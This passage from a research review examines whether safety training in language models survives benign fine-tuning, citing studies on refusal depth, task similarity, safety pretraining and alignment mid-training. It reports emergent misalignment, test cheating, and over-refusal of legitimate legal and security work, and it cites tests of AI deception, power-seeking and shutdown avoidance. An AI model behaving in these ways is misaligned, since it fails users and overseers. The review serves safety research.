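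For the same reason, a map of the loss along only a few directions can miss a sharp one. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) mapped the loss of Llama-3 8B Instruct before and after fine-tuning and found that its structure changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. This suggests that most of the safety landscape survives fine-tuning, but such a map could easily miss the direction that sharpened in Guo and colleagues' model.

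Comparing the two findings properly would require measuring the Hessian on refusals the model had not trained on, in models with different amounts of safety training. Guo and colleagues did not report the curvature of the copies with 256 extra safety examples, which were usually the least safe after benign fine-tuning. If those copies had sharper minima than the released models, curvature could help explain the net harm.

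### Training that favours flat minima

Sharpness-aware training is meant to reduce curvature directly. Each update moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, calculates the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. The adaptive version, ASAM, adjusts how far each weight moves according to its size.

Ung and colleagues suggest using methods that favour wide minima to make safety training last longer. Guo and colleagues instead used ASAM during the benign fine-tuning, so it flattened the Alpaca loss rather than the safety loss. After 100 examples, ASAM lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 18 points in the three versions of Llama and by 31 to 54 points in the three versions of Qwen, compared with ordinary full fine-tuning. The bending theory may explain this, because a task loss with less curvature should bend the path less.

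After 5,000 examples, ASAM helped the copies with about 10,000 extra refusals most, by 18 points for Llama and 23 for Qwen. The released Llama model gained less than 3 points, and the released Qwen model ended slightly less safe. ASAM also preserved more general knowledge in most cases. The team did not report how well the models learned the Alpaca material, so ASAM may simply have taught them less.

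### The first few words of a refusal

A small change in the weights could also do a lot of damage because refusal depends on just the first few tokens of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues found that aligned and base models differ mostly in these tokens when responding to harmful requests, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to such requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Even without safety training, base models tend to continue a refusal once it has begun. Making the Llama 2 base model start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1%.

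The same experiment complicates one of Guo and colleagues' arguments. They found that starting the answer with a refusal phrase lowered the attack success rate of the fine-tuned Llama copies from 85.7% to 34.9% and from 59.6% to 2.1%, and took this as evidence that the earlier safety training had survived. But the experiment showed a similar effect in a base model, so the drop could come from pretraining instead.

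To test whether the first tokens matter during fine-tuning, Qi, Panda and colleagues limited how far training could change them. Their method multiplies the usual gradient for the token at position t by

2 / (1 + rᵝ)

where r is the token's current probability divided by its probability under the original aligned model, and β sets the strength of the limit at that position. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the model learns to favour the token. Once the token is twice as likely as before, the factor is 0.4 at the second to fifth positions, where β is 2, but still 0.97 at later positions, where β is 0.1.

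The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which began with an attack success rate (ASR) of 1.5%.

| Benign task | ASR, ordinary fine-tuning | ASR, first tokens limited | Task score, ordinary | Task score, first tokens limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat summaries (SAMSum) | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries (SQL Create Context) | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

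Limiting changes to a few tokens prevented most of the safety damage from the first two tasks, with little loss of performance. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the team intervened on the proposed cause. However, mathematics scores fell by more than 4 points, and ordinary fine-tuning on these tasks hardly weakened the safety of a second model, Gemma 1.1 7B.

The team also tried to make refusals deeper by training Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 examples in which a refusal often followed up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer, together with ordinary instructions answered by the original model. When they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the trained model continued harmfully 2.8% of the time, compared with 42.1% before. It also lost less safety than the original during benign fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues usually found that finished models lost more safety during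 benign fine-tuning if they had first been trained on 256 extra safety examples. They do not say whether any of those examples placed a refusal after the start of a harmful answer, so it is unclear whether deeper refusals explain the difference. The ordinary instructions may also have helped.

Later papers try to explain why standard safety training stays shallow. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that early tokens receive stronger training signals because they influence every token after them. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that a model's tendency to continue an answer as it began leaves little gradient at later positions, so both supervised fine-tuning and DPO mainly change the opening.

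Shallowness is avoidable, though. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged version of DPO suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO at positions 20 to 100. *SAVeR²*, which trains models to reason about safety, also reports large differences from the base model throughout answers to harmful requests, but only small ones on general prompts. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current alignment as shallow, but its method moves most of the change into a written assessment before the model decides whether to answer.

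Models may also recognise harm long after the opening words of an answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through an answer. The model's internal state at those tokens clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the answer got longer.

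## Which later training data clash with what safety training taught?

Gradients and curvature help explain how fine-tuning weakens refusals, but a developer can't use them to predict which datasets will do it. That depends partly on how the new data relate to the safety data. Safety training seems to last a little longer when its examples don't resemble the later task. In theory, later data do the most damage when their requests resemble those in the safety data but call for different answers, as when a model that refuses too much is trained to help with harmless requests. Data containing mistakes can do much broader damage, but in OpenAI's experiments earlier safety training did not make that damage worse.

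### Safety data that resemble the later task

Hsiung and colleagues also varied this resemblance when they mixed refusals into the instruction tuning of base models. To compare a safety example with an example from the later task, they ran both through a model instruction-tuned without safety data and calculated the cosine similarity between the model's internal states at the last token of each answer.

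They averaged each safety example's similarity to the examples in the later task, then picked the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar safety examples, the same number of least similar ones, and a random selection. They trained a separate copy of the model on each selection, then fine-tuned each copy on Alpaca or SAMSum. The table shows the share of each fine-tuned copy's answers to harmful requests that a classifier flagged as harmful.

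| Model | Later task | No safety data | 1,000 most similar | 1,000 random | 1,000 least similar | Full safety set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Alpaca | 55.3% | 48.3% | 56.3% | 45.3% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | SAMSum | 55.7% | 55.0% | 48.7% | 47.7% | 29.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | Alpaca | 49.7% | 56.0% | 59.3% | 50.3% | 38.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | SAMSum | 85.0% | 85.7% | 80.0% | 77.0% | 53.3% |
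| Gemma 2 2B | Alpaca | 76.3% | 80.7% | 69.7% | 68.3% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 2B | SAMSum | 75.0% | 88.3% | 84.0% | 68.3% | 71.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Alpaca | 78.3% | 79.0% | 81.3% | 77.7% | 63.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAMSum | 85.0% | 60.7% | 59.0% | 58.7% | 52.3% |

The copy with the least similar safety data ended safer than the copy with the most similar data in all 18 comparisons, which include the 5,000-example selections and a small Qwen model. The gap ranged from 1 to 20 points and averaged 6.3.

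Part of that gap existed before the later fine-tuning. The copies with the least similar data started out 3.9 points safer on average, so they may have learned refusal better. Llama 2 7B gives the cleanest comparison because its copies started within half a point of each other and ended 4.7 points apart on average. Judging by the scores, the test probably had about 300 prompts, which would give each score a standard error of nearly 3 points, so the consistent direction of the gaps is better evidence than any single gap. The 5,000-example selections may also understate the effect, since two sets of that size drawn from 7,774 examples must share at least 2,226.

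It is less clear that high similarity is worse than a random choice. On SAMSum, models trained on the random selection ended up safer than those trained on the most similar one in all nine comparisons, but on Alpaca this happened in only three of nine. Alpaca covers so many kinds of request that average similarity to the whole dataset may mean little.

The full safety set left every model safer than no safety data did, by 18 points on average. The 1,000 least similar examples also helped in seven of the eight cases. The 1,000 most similar examples left the model less safe than no safety data in five of the eight, though by less than a point in two of them. The largest difference was 13 points, for Gemma 2 2B after SAMSum. A small safety set that closely resembles the later task may therefore do net harm, but the amount of safety data mattered more than which examples were selected. Adding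 safety examples to the later data mattered even more. When they made up 3% of the SAMSum data, the scores of the Llama 2 7B copies with 5,000 safety examples fell from 36–39% to 2–4%.

### When similar tasks help and when they hurt

This result is unexpected because similar tasks usually help each other. Hsiung and colleagues propose that similar data activate the same internal pathways, which concentrates the later updates on the weights that encode refusal. To test this, they tracked Llama 2 7B while training it on 100 harmful examples. After five steps, the harmfulness score had risen from about 21% to 73% in the copy with the most similar safety data and to 70% in the copy with the least similar. Safety collapsed almost immediately in both copies, and the 3-point gap is too small to give the explanation much support.

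Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, offers a more precise account using a simple linear network that learns two tasks in turn. Let a be the similarity of the two tasks' input features and b the similarity of the outputs that those features should produce, each from 0 to 1. On average,

transfer = a(2b − a)

retention = 1 − a²(a² − 2ab + 1)

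Transfer is how well the network does on the second task before training on it, and retention is how well it does on the first task after learning the second. On both scales, 1 is perfect, 0 is as good as an untrained network, and a negative number is worse than that.

| Inputs | Outputs | a | b | Transfer | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Different | Similar | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
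| Different | Different | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
| Similar | Different | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.63 | −0.32 |

The usual expectation holds when similar inputs call for similar outputs. When they call for different outputs, the network starts the second task with confident wrong answers, and correcting them destroys what it learned from the first. With enough data, this network still learns the second task perfectly, so there is no negative transfer in the sense of a lower final score. This fits the finding that refusal training rarely lowers final performance on later tasks.

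Refusals and ordinary assistance can easily fall into the last row. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program shares words with a violent request, but the model should answer the first and refuse the second.

The experiments by Ung and colleagues show a similar pattern. Performance on BBQ, which often rewards declining to choose, fell most after training on multiple-choice tasks that reward a definite answer. Performance on ToxiGenQA, a two-way judgement, fell most after training on yes-or-no questions. Performance on the free-form dialogues, which shared no format with the later tasks, fell much less on average. These tasks also differed in ways other than format, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

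Other studies differ on how similarity affects forgetting. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021), which studied a nonlinear network, found that high output similarity made early forgetting faster. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) found the most forgetting in image classifiers at intermediate similarity. Hiratani's formula also gives the lowest retention at intermediate similarity when the outputs match exactly (b = 1), but retention only drops to 0.94, at a = 0.5.

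Hsiung and colleagues' measure cannot separate the effect of the request from that of the answer, because the internal state at the end of an answer reflects both. A better test would vary the similarity of the requests while keeping the kind of answer fixed, and then do the reverse. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* describes the loss of safety as task-dependent but "not similarity based". Its evidence is that gradients can identify damaging examples within benign data, which does not rule out a separate effect of similarity.

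To find clashes in individual examples, Bach and colleagues suggest comparing each answer with what the aligned model would have predicted. They expect the most damage from examples where the two differ greatly, which could explain why the examples with large gradients did the most harm in their experiments. Such a mismatch resembles Hiratani's worst case, where a familiar request comes with an unfamiliar answer.

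### When later training has to undo refusals

Over-refusal is the most obvious source of clashes between later training data and safety training. Safety training usually pairs harmful requests with refusals, but harmful requests also contain harmless words and phrasings. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn to refuse in response to these harmless cues too. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that over-refusal occurs even when every label in the safety data is correct.

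If later data answer harmless requests that the model would have refused, they directly train it to refuse less. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, found that the model can then refuse fewer harmful requests too. Safety training that makes a model refuse more harmless requests could therefore leave it less safe after benign fine-tuning. This might help explain why adding slightly more refusals backfired in Guo and colleagues' experiment, but Guo and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the explanation remains untested.

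Professionals whose ordinary work involves crime or attacks run into refusals inherited from safety training. Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, asked five open models to translate and summarise 100 passages from public rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The researchers chose the most severe passages, mostly about sexual offences, so the refusal rates are probably higher than in everyday court work.

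| Model | Summaries refused | Translations refused | Summaries with a disclaimer | Translations with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.2% | 6.4% | 3.7% | 9.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 14.7% | 7.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Apertus 70B | 0% | 0.2% | 10.5% | 8.1% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 0.2% | 8.2% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gemma almost never refused but added a warning to a quarter of its translations, so measuring only refusal rates would miss most of the problem. Explaining the setting doesn't always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports that four small open models refused more when the prompt described a legal context, and that the size of the increase varied by language.

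The pattern in computer security is similar. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests from students defending live systems in a sanctioned competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, counting vague answers as refusals. The rate was 43.8% for securing systems and 34.3% for analysing malware, but zero for reading logs. The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorisation, and 13.7% of the same requests with the mention removed. Refused requests also tended to be close in meaning to other refused requests, as one would expect if the models were generalising from the harmful examples in their safety training.

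These studies measured finished models in use. They show that later legal or security data would often clash with a model's refusals, but they don't show that the refusals would make those data harder to learn.

Evidence from medicine suggests that safety training hinders later fine-tuning only slightly, if at all. *RefusalGuard* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on medical exam questions with ordinary LoRA and with a method that protects the internal features behind refusal. Ordinary LoRA scored slightly higher on the medical task but weakened refusal much more. If refusals seriously hindered learning medicine, protecting them should have lowered the medical score by more. Medical training also does not always weaken safety. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were safer than their general counterparts,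 while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe.

*Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) seems at first to show that inherited decisions resist fine-tuning. The study had two models decide whether to remove or allow online content without a stated policy. It then fine-tuned them with LoRA on decisions made under a stricter or looser policy and counted how many of the original decisions changed. After training on a stricter hate-speech policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reversed only 21% of its earlier decisions to allow a post, compared with 48% when it simply received the policy as an instruction.

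However, Barreto and colleagues counted every post that the model had allowed as a conflict with the stricter policy. The fine-tuned Llama reversed its decision on 75% of the hateful posts and 79% of the offensive ones, but there were only 28 such posts. It reversed only 5% of the other 99, which the policy gave little reason to remove. The model therefore seems to have learned the policy fairly well, despite the low overall reversal rate. In three of the four medical tests, the training set had only about 500 examples instead of the planned 1,500. There was also no base model for comparison, so even real resistance could have come from pretraining.

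### Data with unintended mistakes

A company that means no harm may also train on data that contain mistakes, such as wrong advice or insecure code. Models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad answer can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

One hypothesis is that earlier alignment makes fine-tuning on bad advice more likely to cause other bad behavior. A model trained to be a good assistant may have learned to associate sound advice with good conduct in general. Training it to give bad advice would then be evidence that the assistant is a bad character, and the model would pick up that character's other habits too. A model without this association might learn only to give bad advice.

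Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tested part of this at OpenAI. They fine-tuned the ordinary GPT-4o and a "helpful-only" version, which had been post-trained without refusals and then trained to answer every request. Each training set had 6,000 requests in one area, such as health, law, car maintenance or code, with either correct or wrong answers. Wrong answers made both versions broadly misaligned to a similar degree, as measured by 44 unrelated questions, so safety training had neither increased nor reduced the misalignment. Correct answers did not make either version broadly misaligned.

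Safety training helped under reinforcement learning. When the team rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that starting behaviour matters more in reinforcement learning because the model learns from its own answers.

The comparison also favoured safety training when the data had no intended faults. After fine-tuning on human-written answers, the safety-trained GPT-4o scored below 1% for misalignment as long as its answers stayed coherent. The helpful-only version scored 7% before fine-tuning, mainly because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to users who had asked for ordinary advice. Fine-tuning it on benign human-written data, or on data that taught it to cheat on coding tasks, raised its score to as much as three times that level. Learning to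 answer every request may have caused the initial problems, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to safety training.

These results count against the idea that learning to refuse widens the damage. They are weaker evidence on whether learning to be a good assistant does, because the helpful-only models had also learned to be helpful. Testing that would require comparing them with a base model that had no assistant training.

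The bad character, if there is one, probably comes from pretraining. Wang and colleagues used a tool trained on the base model to break down GPT-4o's internal activity into about two million features. One feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it reduced misalignment in the models trained on wrong answers.

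A model's starting tendencies explain only part of what happens. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compared pretrained Qwen models with misaligned versions of their instruction-tuned counterparts, question by question. The harmlessness of the pretrained and misaligned models' answers had an average correlation of about 0.3, which accounts for roughly 9% of the variation. Internal activity on a question before the narrow fine-tuning predicted between 20% and 50% of the variation, in both the pretrained and the instruction-tuned models. The study did not compare models with and without safety training. It also found that training on the highest-rated chemistry answers from a public forum caused some broad misalignment, although the lowest-rated answers caused more. Careful selection by users may therefore not remove the risk.

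Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the explanation based on character and favour one based on similarity. In 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more malicious answers to questions that were closer to the faulty training data in the original model's internal space. The average rank correlation between distance and malice was −0.73. Models that were only told to act as an evil character did not show this pattern. The correlation probably overstates the relationship, because the team averaged scores in groups of up to 20 questions and used the layer that gave the best result. However, changing only the format of the training data, from advice to code or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half, which a general switch to a bad character would not obviously explain.

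### Presenting the fault as permitted

The context of a wrong answer also affects how far the damage spreads. In inoculation prompting, the training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, and the developer leaves that request out when the model is in use. For example, if the training data contains code that only passes the supplied tests, the prompt asks for code that only passes those tests. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, found that this reduced the unwanted behaviour in four settings without much loss of the skills they wanted to teach. Another 2025 paper with the same title reports that adding a single system prompt to the training data can limit unwanted side effects.

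This fits the hypothesis about character, since a good assistant might also write bad code when someone asks for it. A simpler explanation is that, with such a prompt, the model already predicts the faulty answer fairly well, so training has less to change. This is consistent with Wichers and colleagues' finding that the best prompts were those that drew out the behaviour most strongly before training. If so, the damage should grow the more the training answer differs from the one the model would have given, as Bach and colleagues expect for benign data.

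The protection is incomplete. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) reports that the unwanted behaviour can still appear under unrelated prompts, and that the technique can hinder learning of the wanted behaviour. In that paper, treating a small set of clean examples differently from the faulty ones reduced both problems. Both the original technique and this variant require the developer to know what is wrong with the data, so neither helps with unnoticed mistakes.

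## When does earlier alignment make later training safer?

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) gives the usual argument for teaching safety during pretraining or mid-training: further fine-tuning quickly erases what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning, but what it learned in pretraining lasts much better.

In several experiments, models trained on safety data early were safer after later training than similar models that weren't. The best evidence comes from one project that rewrote harmful text in the pretraining data and another that used mid-training to teach models to reason about safety. The benefit is smaller or absent when later data contradict what the model learned earlier, and in some cases it appears on multiple-choice questions but not in realistic tasks.

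### Rewriting harmful text in pretraining

The team behind *Safety Pretraining*, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, rated web documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful) and changed the harmful ones in four ways:

- They rewrote documents rated 1 to 3 to put the content in context. For example, a web page showing a postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains the picture to a child.
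- They turned documents rated 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one person asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why.
- They turned those dialogues into educational articles about the ethics of such requests, which they call moral education.
- They inserted a special tag at random points in harmful passages, so that the model would learn to predict the tag when text became harmful.

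The tag also makes Safe Beam Search possible, in which the model generates several continuations at once and repeatedly drops the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different versions of the data. Every model then had the same instruction tuning, with about 10% refusal examples, so the experiment compares safety training in both pretraining and instruction tuning with safety training in instruction tuning alone. The models all seemed about equally safe after instruction tuning, but their safety differed widely after benign fine-tuning on the math problems in GSM8K.

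| Pretraining text | ASR after GSM8K | Average on nine ability tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only documents rated 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Documents rated 0, plus rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% | not listed |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

The safety score (100 minus the ASR) was 80.0 with the extra safety training and 61.2 without it, a net harm of −18.8 points (that is, a benefit), and average ability barely changed. Keeping only the safest documents lowered safety, perhaps because a model that has never seen harmful text does not learn how to respond to it. Filters that remove knowledge of one dangerous subject have a different purpose. Each row of the table adds to the one before, so the apparent contribution of each ingredient might depend on the order.

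The paper's best result, an ASR of about 8%, comes from models that also had the tags in pretraining, and was probably measured with Safe Beam Search. A model that had ordinary pretraining and saw the tags only during instruction tuning ended at about 30%, and the team concludes from this comparison that the tags have to come early. However, the second model also lacked the rewritten text, the refusals and the moral education. Tags in pretraining lowered the ASR from 20% to 8%, and tags in instruction tuning lowered it from 38.8% to 30%. The timing of the tags may therefore matter much less than the gap between 8% and 30% suggests.

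### When to start

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of data to study timing. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens each and introduced the safety data at the beginning, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. Before adding it, they trained the models only on text with the safest rating.

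| Start of safety data | Tokens remaining at the start | Average on seven ability tests | TriviaQA (factual questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% |

Introducing safety data earlier did not reduce ability. The earliest start scored slightly higher on average, mostly because of TriviaQA. Without that test, the four averages lie between 40.5% and 41.3%. The rewritten documents may have preserved facts that the safe-only text left out.

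The team measured safety in the base models, after instruction tuning that included refusals, and after one pass of fine-tuning on GSM8K. With ordinary decoding, the safest base models were those that first received safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one that never received any. Introducing safety data in the middle of pretraining also worked best after instruction tuning.

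Sam and colleagues are inconsistent about which start worked best after fine-tuning on GSM8K. In the abstract, they favour a start at 20% to 60% and say its benefits are clearest after benign fine-tuning. They favour 0% or 20% in the caption to the GSM8K results, and roughly 20% in the main text. Only a 20% start fits all three descriptions, so the case for waiting until 60% rests on results from before benign fine-tuning.

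With Safe Beam Search, starting at 0% was best at all three stages. This makes sense because the method depends on how well the model predicts the tag, and an early start gives the model more training in that. Early starts also made it easier to tell harmful text from safe text using the model's internal states. However, starting at 20% or 60% made models using Safe Beam Search more resistant to GCG, the attack that adds an optimised string to a request. Under ordinary decoding, timing made no noticeable difference to GCG resistance.

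If starting safety data at 20% of pretraining is better than starting at 0% after fine-tuning on GSM8K, then safety data in the first fifth of pretraining was slightly harmful on net compared with safe web text in the same place. The advantage of the 20% start is far from certain, because the reported variation seems to come from sampling answers repeatedly rather than repeating the pretraining, so it does not show how much two identical pretraining runs would differ.

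An earlier start also means more safety data, so the experiment changes timing and amount together. Sam and colleagues argue that timing itself must matter, because more safety data did not consistently make models safer. But that result could also occur if there is an ideal amount of safety data and exceeding it makes models less safe, regardless of timing.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) varied when models saw alignment data while keeping the amount fixed. The researchers added short first-person reflections to about 10% of their pretraining documents. In each reflection, an imagined assistant comments on the preceding text in light of a constitution, a written statement of values. One 3-billion-parameter model saw the reflections throughout 500 billion tokens of pretraining, and another saw the same reflections only in the final stage. Both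 then had identical post-training.

The early version followed the constitution better. It also made fewer risky choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in its training, while the late version did no better on them than models without reflections. The gap between the early and late versions on these dilemmas was 19 points, compared with about 4 in a smaller experiment (1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens). But the late version resisted jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, at least as well as the early one. Starting early thus seems to help a model's values more than its refusals.

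These results were measured after post-training in which 10% of the prompts concerned safety, so they do not show how safe either version would remain after benign fine-tuning. The post-training answers also expressed the same persona as the reflections, and the benefits were smaller when the team used the original answers to the same prompts instead.

### Teaching safety as reasoning

Mid-training takes far less data than pretraining from scratch. For *Safety Mid-Training*, Zhao and colleagues collected about 185,000 prompts, 77% harmless and 23% harmful. For each prompt, the model they were about to train wrote a structured document covering the user's goal, the relevant knowledge, the possible consequences and the best way to respond. It then wrote its reasoning and an answer. Another model filtered the results, leaving about 200 million tokens.

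The model follows the same steps for mathematics problems as for requests for help with stealing passwords. The hope is that it will refuse harmful requests because it has worked out what an answer would lead to, using skills it also needs for ordinary tasks. Later training on those tasks should then exercise these skills instead of overwriting them.

Mid-training reduced the average ASR of three Qwen3 base models from 25–34% to 5–8%. The team then fine-tuned them on about 10,000 examples. The outcome of this stage depends strongly on who wrote the answers (see the section on controls), so the table gives two comparisons. In the first, the data contained no safety examples and each model learned from its own reasoning. In the second, both models learned from reasoning by Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the figures are averages over a general dataset, a safety dataset and an equal mix of the two.

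| Model | ASR, base, own reasoning | ASR, mid-trained, own reasoning | ASR, base, Claude's reasoning | ASR, mid-trained, Claude's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 26.3% | 11.2% | 20.8% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.6% | 7.6% | 26.2% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3 8B | 11.6% | 5.1% | 12.6% | 6.7% |

The comparison using Claude's reasoning is fairer, because a mid-trained model that writes its own training data may write more careful data. In that comparison, mid-training still lowered the ASR by 6 to 17 points. On general tests, the mid-trained models scored 0.5 points lower, 4.7 points higher and 0.2 points higher than the base models, in order of size, so there was no clear negative transfer. The own-reasoning comparison is closer to benign fine-tuning, because its later data were purely general. Training on those data raised the mid-trained models' ASR by at most 3 points.

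The benefit also survived reinforcement learning. When the team trained the 4-billion-parameter models with GRPO on a mixture of general and safety prompts, the mid-trained model finished 5.9 points safer than the base model. Using only general prompts, with no reward for safety, lowered the base model's final safety by 13.2 points and the mid-trained model's by 1.4. The gap between them was therefore

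5.9 + 13.2 − 1.4 = 17.7 points

With the mixed prompts, the mid-trained model also finished 4 points ahead on general tests. Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to testing whether earlier safety training makes later RL less effective, and the result suggests the opposite. But more than three quarters of the mid-training prompts were harmless, and practice on those could explain the higher scores.

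Zhao and colleagues also checked whether the extra training alone made the models safer. Mid-training on the same amount of data with only harmless prompts left the ASR high, so the safety content was necessary. However, they ran this check before fine-tuning, and a full test would also fine-tune the control model.

When the team used the reasoning data for ordinary SFT of the 4-billion-parameter base model, the ASR was 22.8%, the same as after a standard SFT run. Using the same data for mid-training instead gave an ASR of 7.5%. Both runs started from the same base model, so the difference must come from how they trained it. In mid-training, for example, the model also learns to predict the prompts. It is not clear why such details would matter so much.

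The rewritten text from *Safety Pretraining* gave less lasting protection when it was added after pretraining. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models on about 2.7 billion tokens of it before fine-tuning. The 1.7-billion-parameter model ended with an ASR of 12.4% when half the fine-tuning examples were about safety, but 37.1% when none were. The original experiment used far more of this text throughout pretraining, and its models also had refusal training before GSM8K, so either difference could explain the weaker protection.

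### Documents about well-behaved AI systems

*Alignment Pretraining* focuses more on whether a model would itself deceive people, seek power or avoid being shut down than on whether it refuses harmful requests. The researchers suspected that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave partly from text about AI in their training data. They wrote millions of synthetic papers, news articles and stories in which an AI faces a tempting choice and does the right thing. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens, and these documents made up about 1% of the data.

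The test has 4,174 questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. Training on the documents reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions used as starting points for the documents, and from 40% to 6% on the rest. Generic fiction about kind AI companions was much less effective, so the documents may need to resemble the situations in the test.

The next table shows how the timing of the documents affected results on the first group of questions. For every model, the later stages followed the SFT and DPO recipe from Olmo 3. All the prompts told the model it was an AI.

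| When the documents appeared | Document tokens | Misaligned choices, base model | Misaligned choices after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 41.0% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 20.2% |
| A short stage after mid-training | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 14.4% |

Documents added latest in training had the strongest immediate effect, but post-training removed more of it. The model trained on them still ended only 2 points behind the one that had seen 11 times as many documents from the start, so a developer who judged the late stage by forgetting alone would underrate it. General ability fell by 2 to 4 points.

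*Alignment Pretraining* also includes a long benign fine-tuning stage, on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models kept roughly the level of misalignment they had after post-training, so those trained with the documents remained much less misaligned. Elasticity predicts that the misaligned choices of the model trained without the documents would rise back towards the pretrained level, but they did not. However, the fine-tuning data used the same multiple-choice format as the test, which may have helped keep the models' answers stable.

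The protection did not extend to fine-tuning on harmful advice. All the models became broadly misaligned after the team fine-tuned them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and no pretraining mixture was consistently better than the others.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described a test of the same documents on a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, trained a second on the same number of tokens about misaligned AI, and left a third unchanged. All three then went through reasoning training, including RL, but no safety training.

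On the multiple-choice questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In conversation, the copies trained on either kind of document behaved somewhat better than the unchanged one. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly. Early alignment did no evident harm here, but its benefit appeared mostly in tests that resembled the training material.

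Surprisingly, documents about misaligned AI can help. OpenAI suggests that they may make the model more aware of alignment problems, which could make good behaviour easier to learn later. *Alignment Pretraining* also found a benefit. After post-training, a model trained on such documents throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 27% of the time, compared with 41% for the model without synthetic documents. But when the documents came only in mid-training or afterwards, the rate was about 47%.

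### When later data contradict the lesson

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how little contradictory data it takes to undo this kind of training. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships. They mid-trained some models on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both aims led to the same choice.

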